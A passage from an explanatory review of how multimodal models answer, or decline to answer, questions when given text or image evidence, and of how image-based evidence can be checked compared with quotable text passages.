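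Their figures support the narrower conclusion that the models were restrained in answering from text but made poor use of visual evidence. When text distractors replaced image distractors, Claude's wrong answers fell from 13.9% to 7.9% and its declines rose from 50.8% to 63.2%. The change was larger for the open model Keye-1.5-8B, whose wrong answers fell from 71.4% to 16.3% while its declines rose from 19.2% to 82.8%. If the text had misled the models, they should have given more wrong answers. Instead, they seem to have searched the text for an answer, found none and declined, without using the image that contained the answer.

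The distractors in this benchmark are mostly unhelpful rather than contradictory. Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, tested contradictions more directly by altering answerable questions so that the image or text was missing, degraded or in conflict. Models tended to decline to answer when evidence was missing, but tried to reconcile evidence that was degraded or contradictory. The researchers conclude that better prompts will not be enough and models need training in when to decline.

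### Checking a passage and checking a picture

A retrieved passage is text, like the answer the model has to write. If a report contains the sentence "The larger dog is called Max", the model can quote it and a reader can find it. Trust-Align therefore has a separate model check whether each cited document supports the statement. A photograph of the dog has no sentence to quote, so the image encoder first has to capture the lettering on the dog's name tag, and the language model then has to interpret the encoder's vectors correctly.

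Checking text also requires judgment. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning over passages, treats a step as faithful if each of its claims is stated in the passages or follows logically from them. Deciding this requires understanding the passages, which is why searching for the answer's words matched human labels less often than Gemini did in *Sufficient Context*.

For images, one substitute for quoting is to change the picture and see whether the model's confidence in a claim changes. *Look Again Before You Abstain* (2026) starts from a measure much like Ahmed and colleagues' evidence advantage. It compares a claim's average log-probability per token when the model is given the real image and when it is given a black one.

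Since this comparison does not show which part of the image mattered, the method can also black out just the object in question. For claims about left and right, it flips the image horizontally. If the larger dog is on the left, flipping the image makes that claim false, so the model should assign it a lower probability.

These scores measure whether a claim depends on the image, not whether it is true. Suppose the dog's tag reads "Max" but the model misreads it as "Rex". The image makes "Rex" more probable, so the false claim gets a high score. A true claim that the dog is brown might get a low score, because "brown" was already probable without the image. With a text passage, a reader could check both dependence and truth by looking for the words.

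The difference also affects how to label training data. A developer can label whether a passage has enough information to answer a question and reuse that label for every text model that receives the full passage, but the right label for an image depends partly on what each model can make out.
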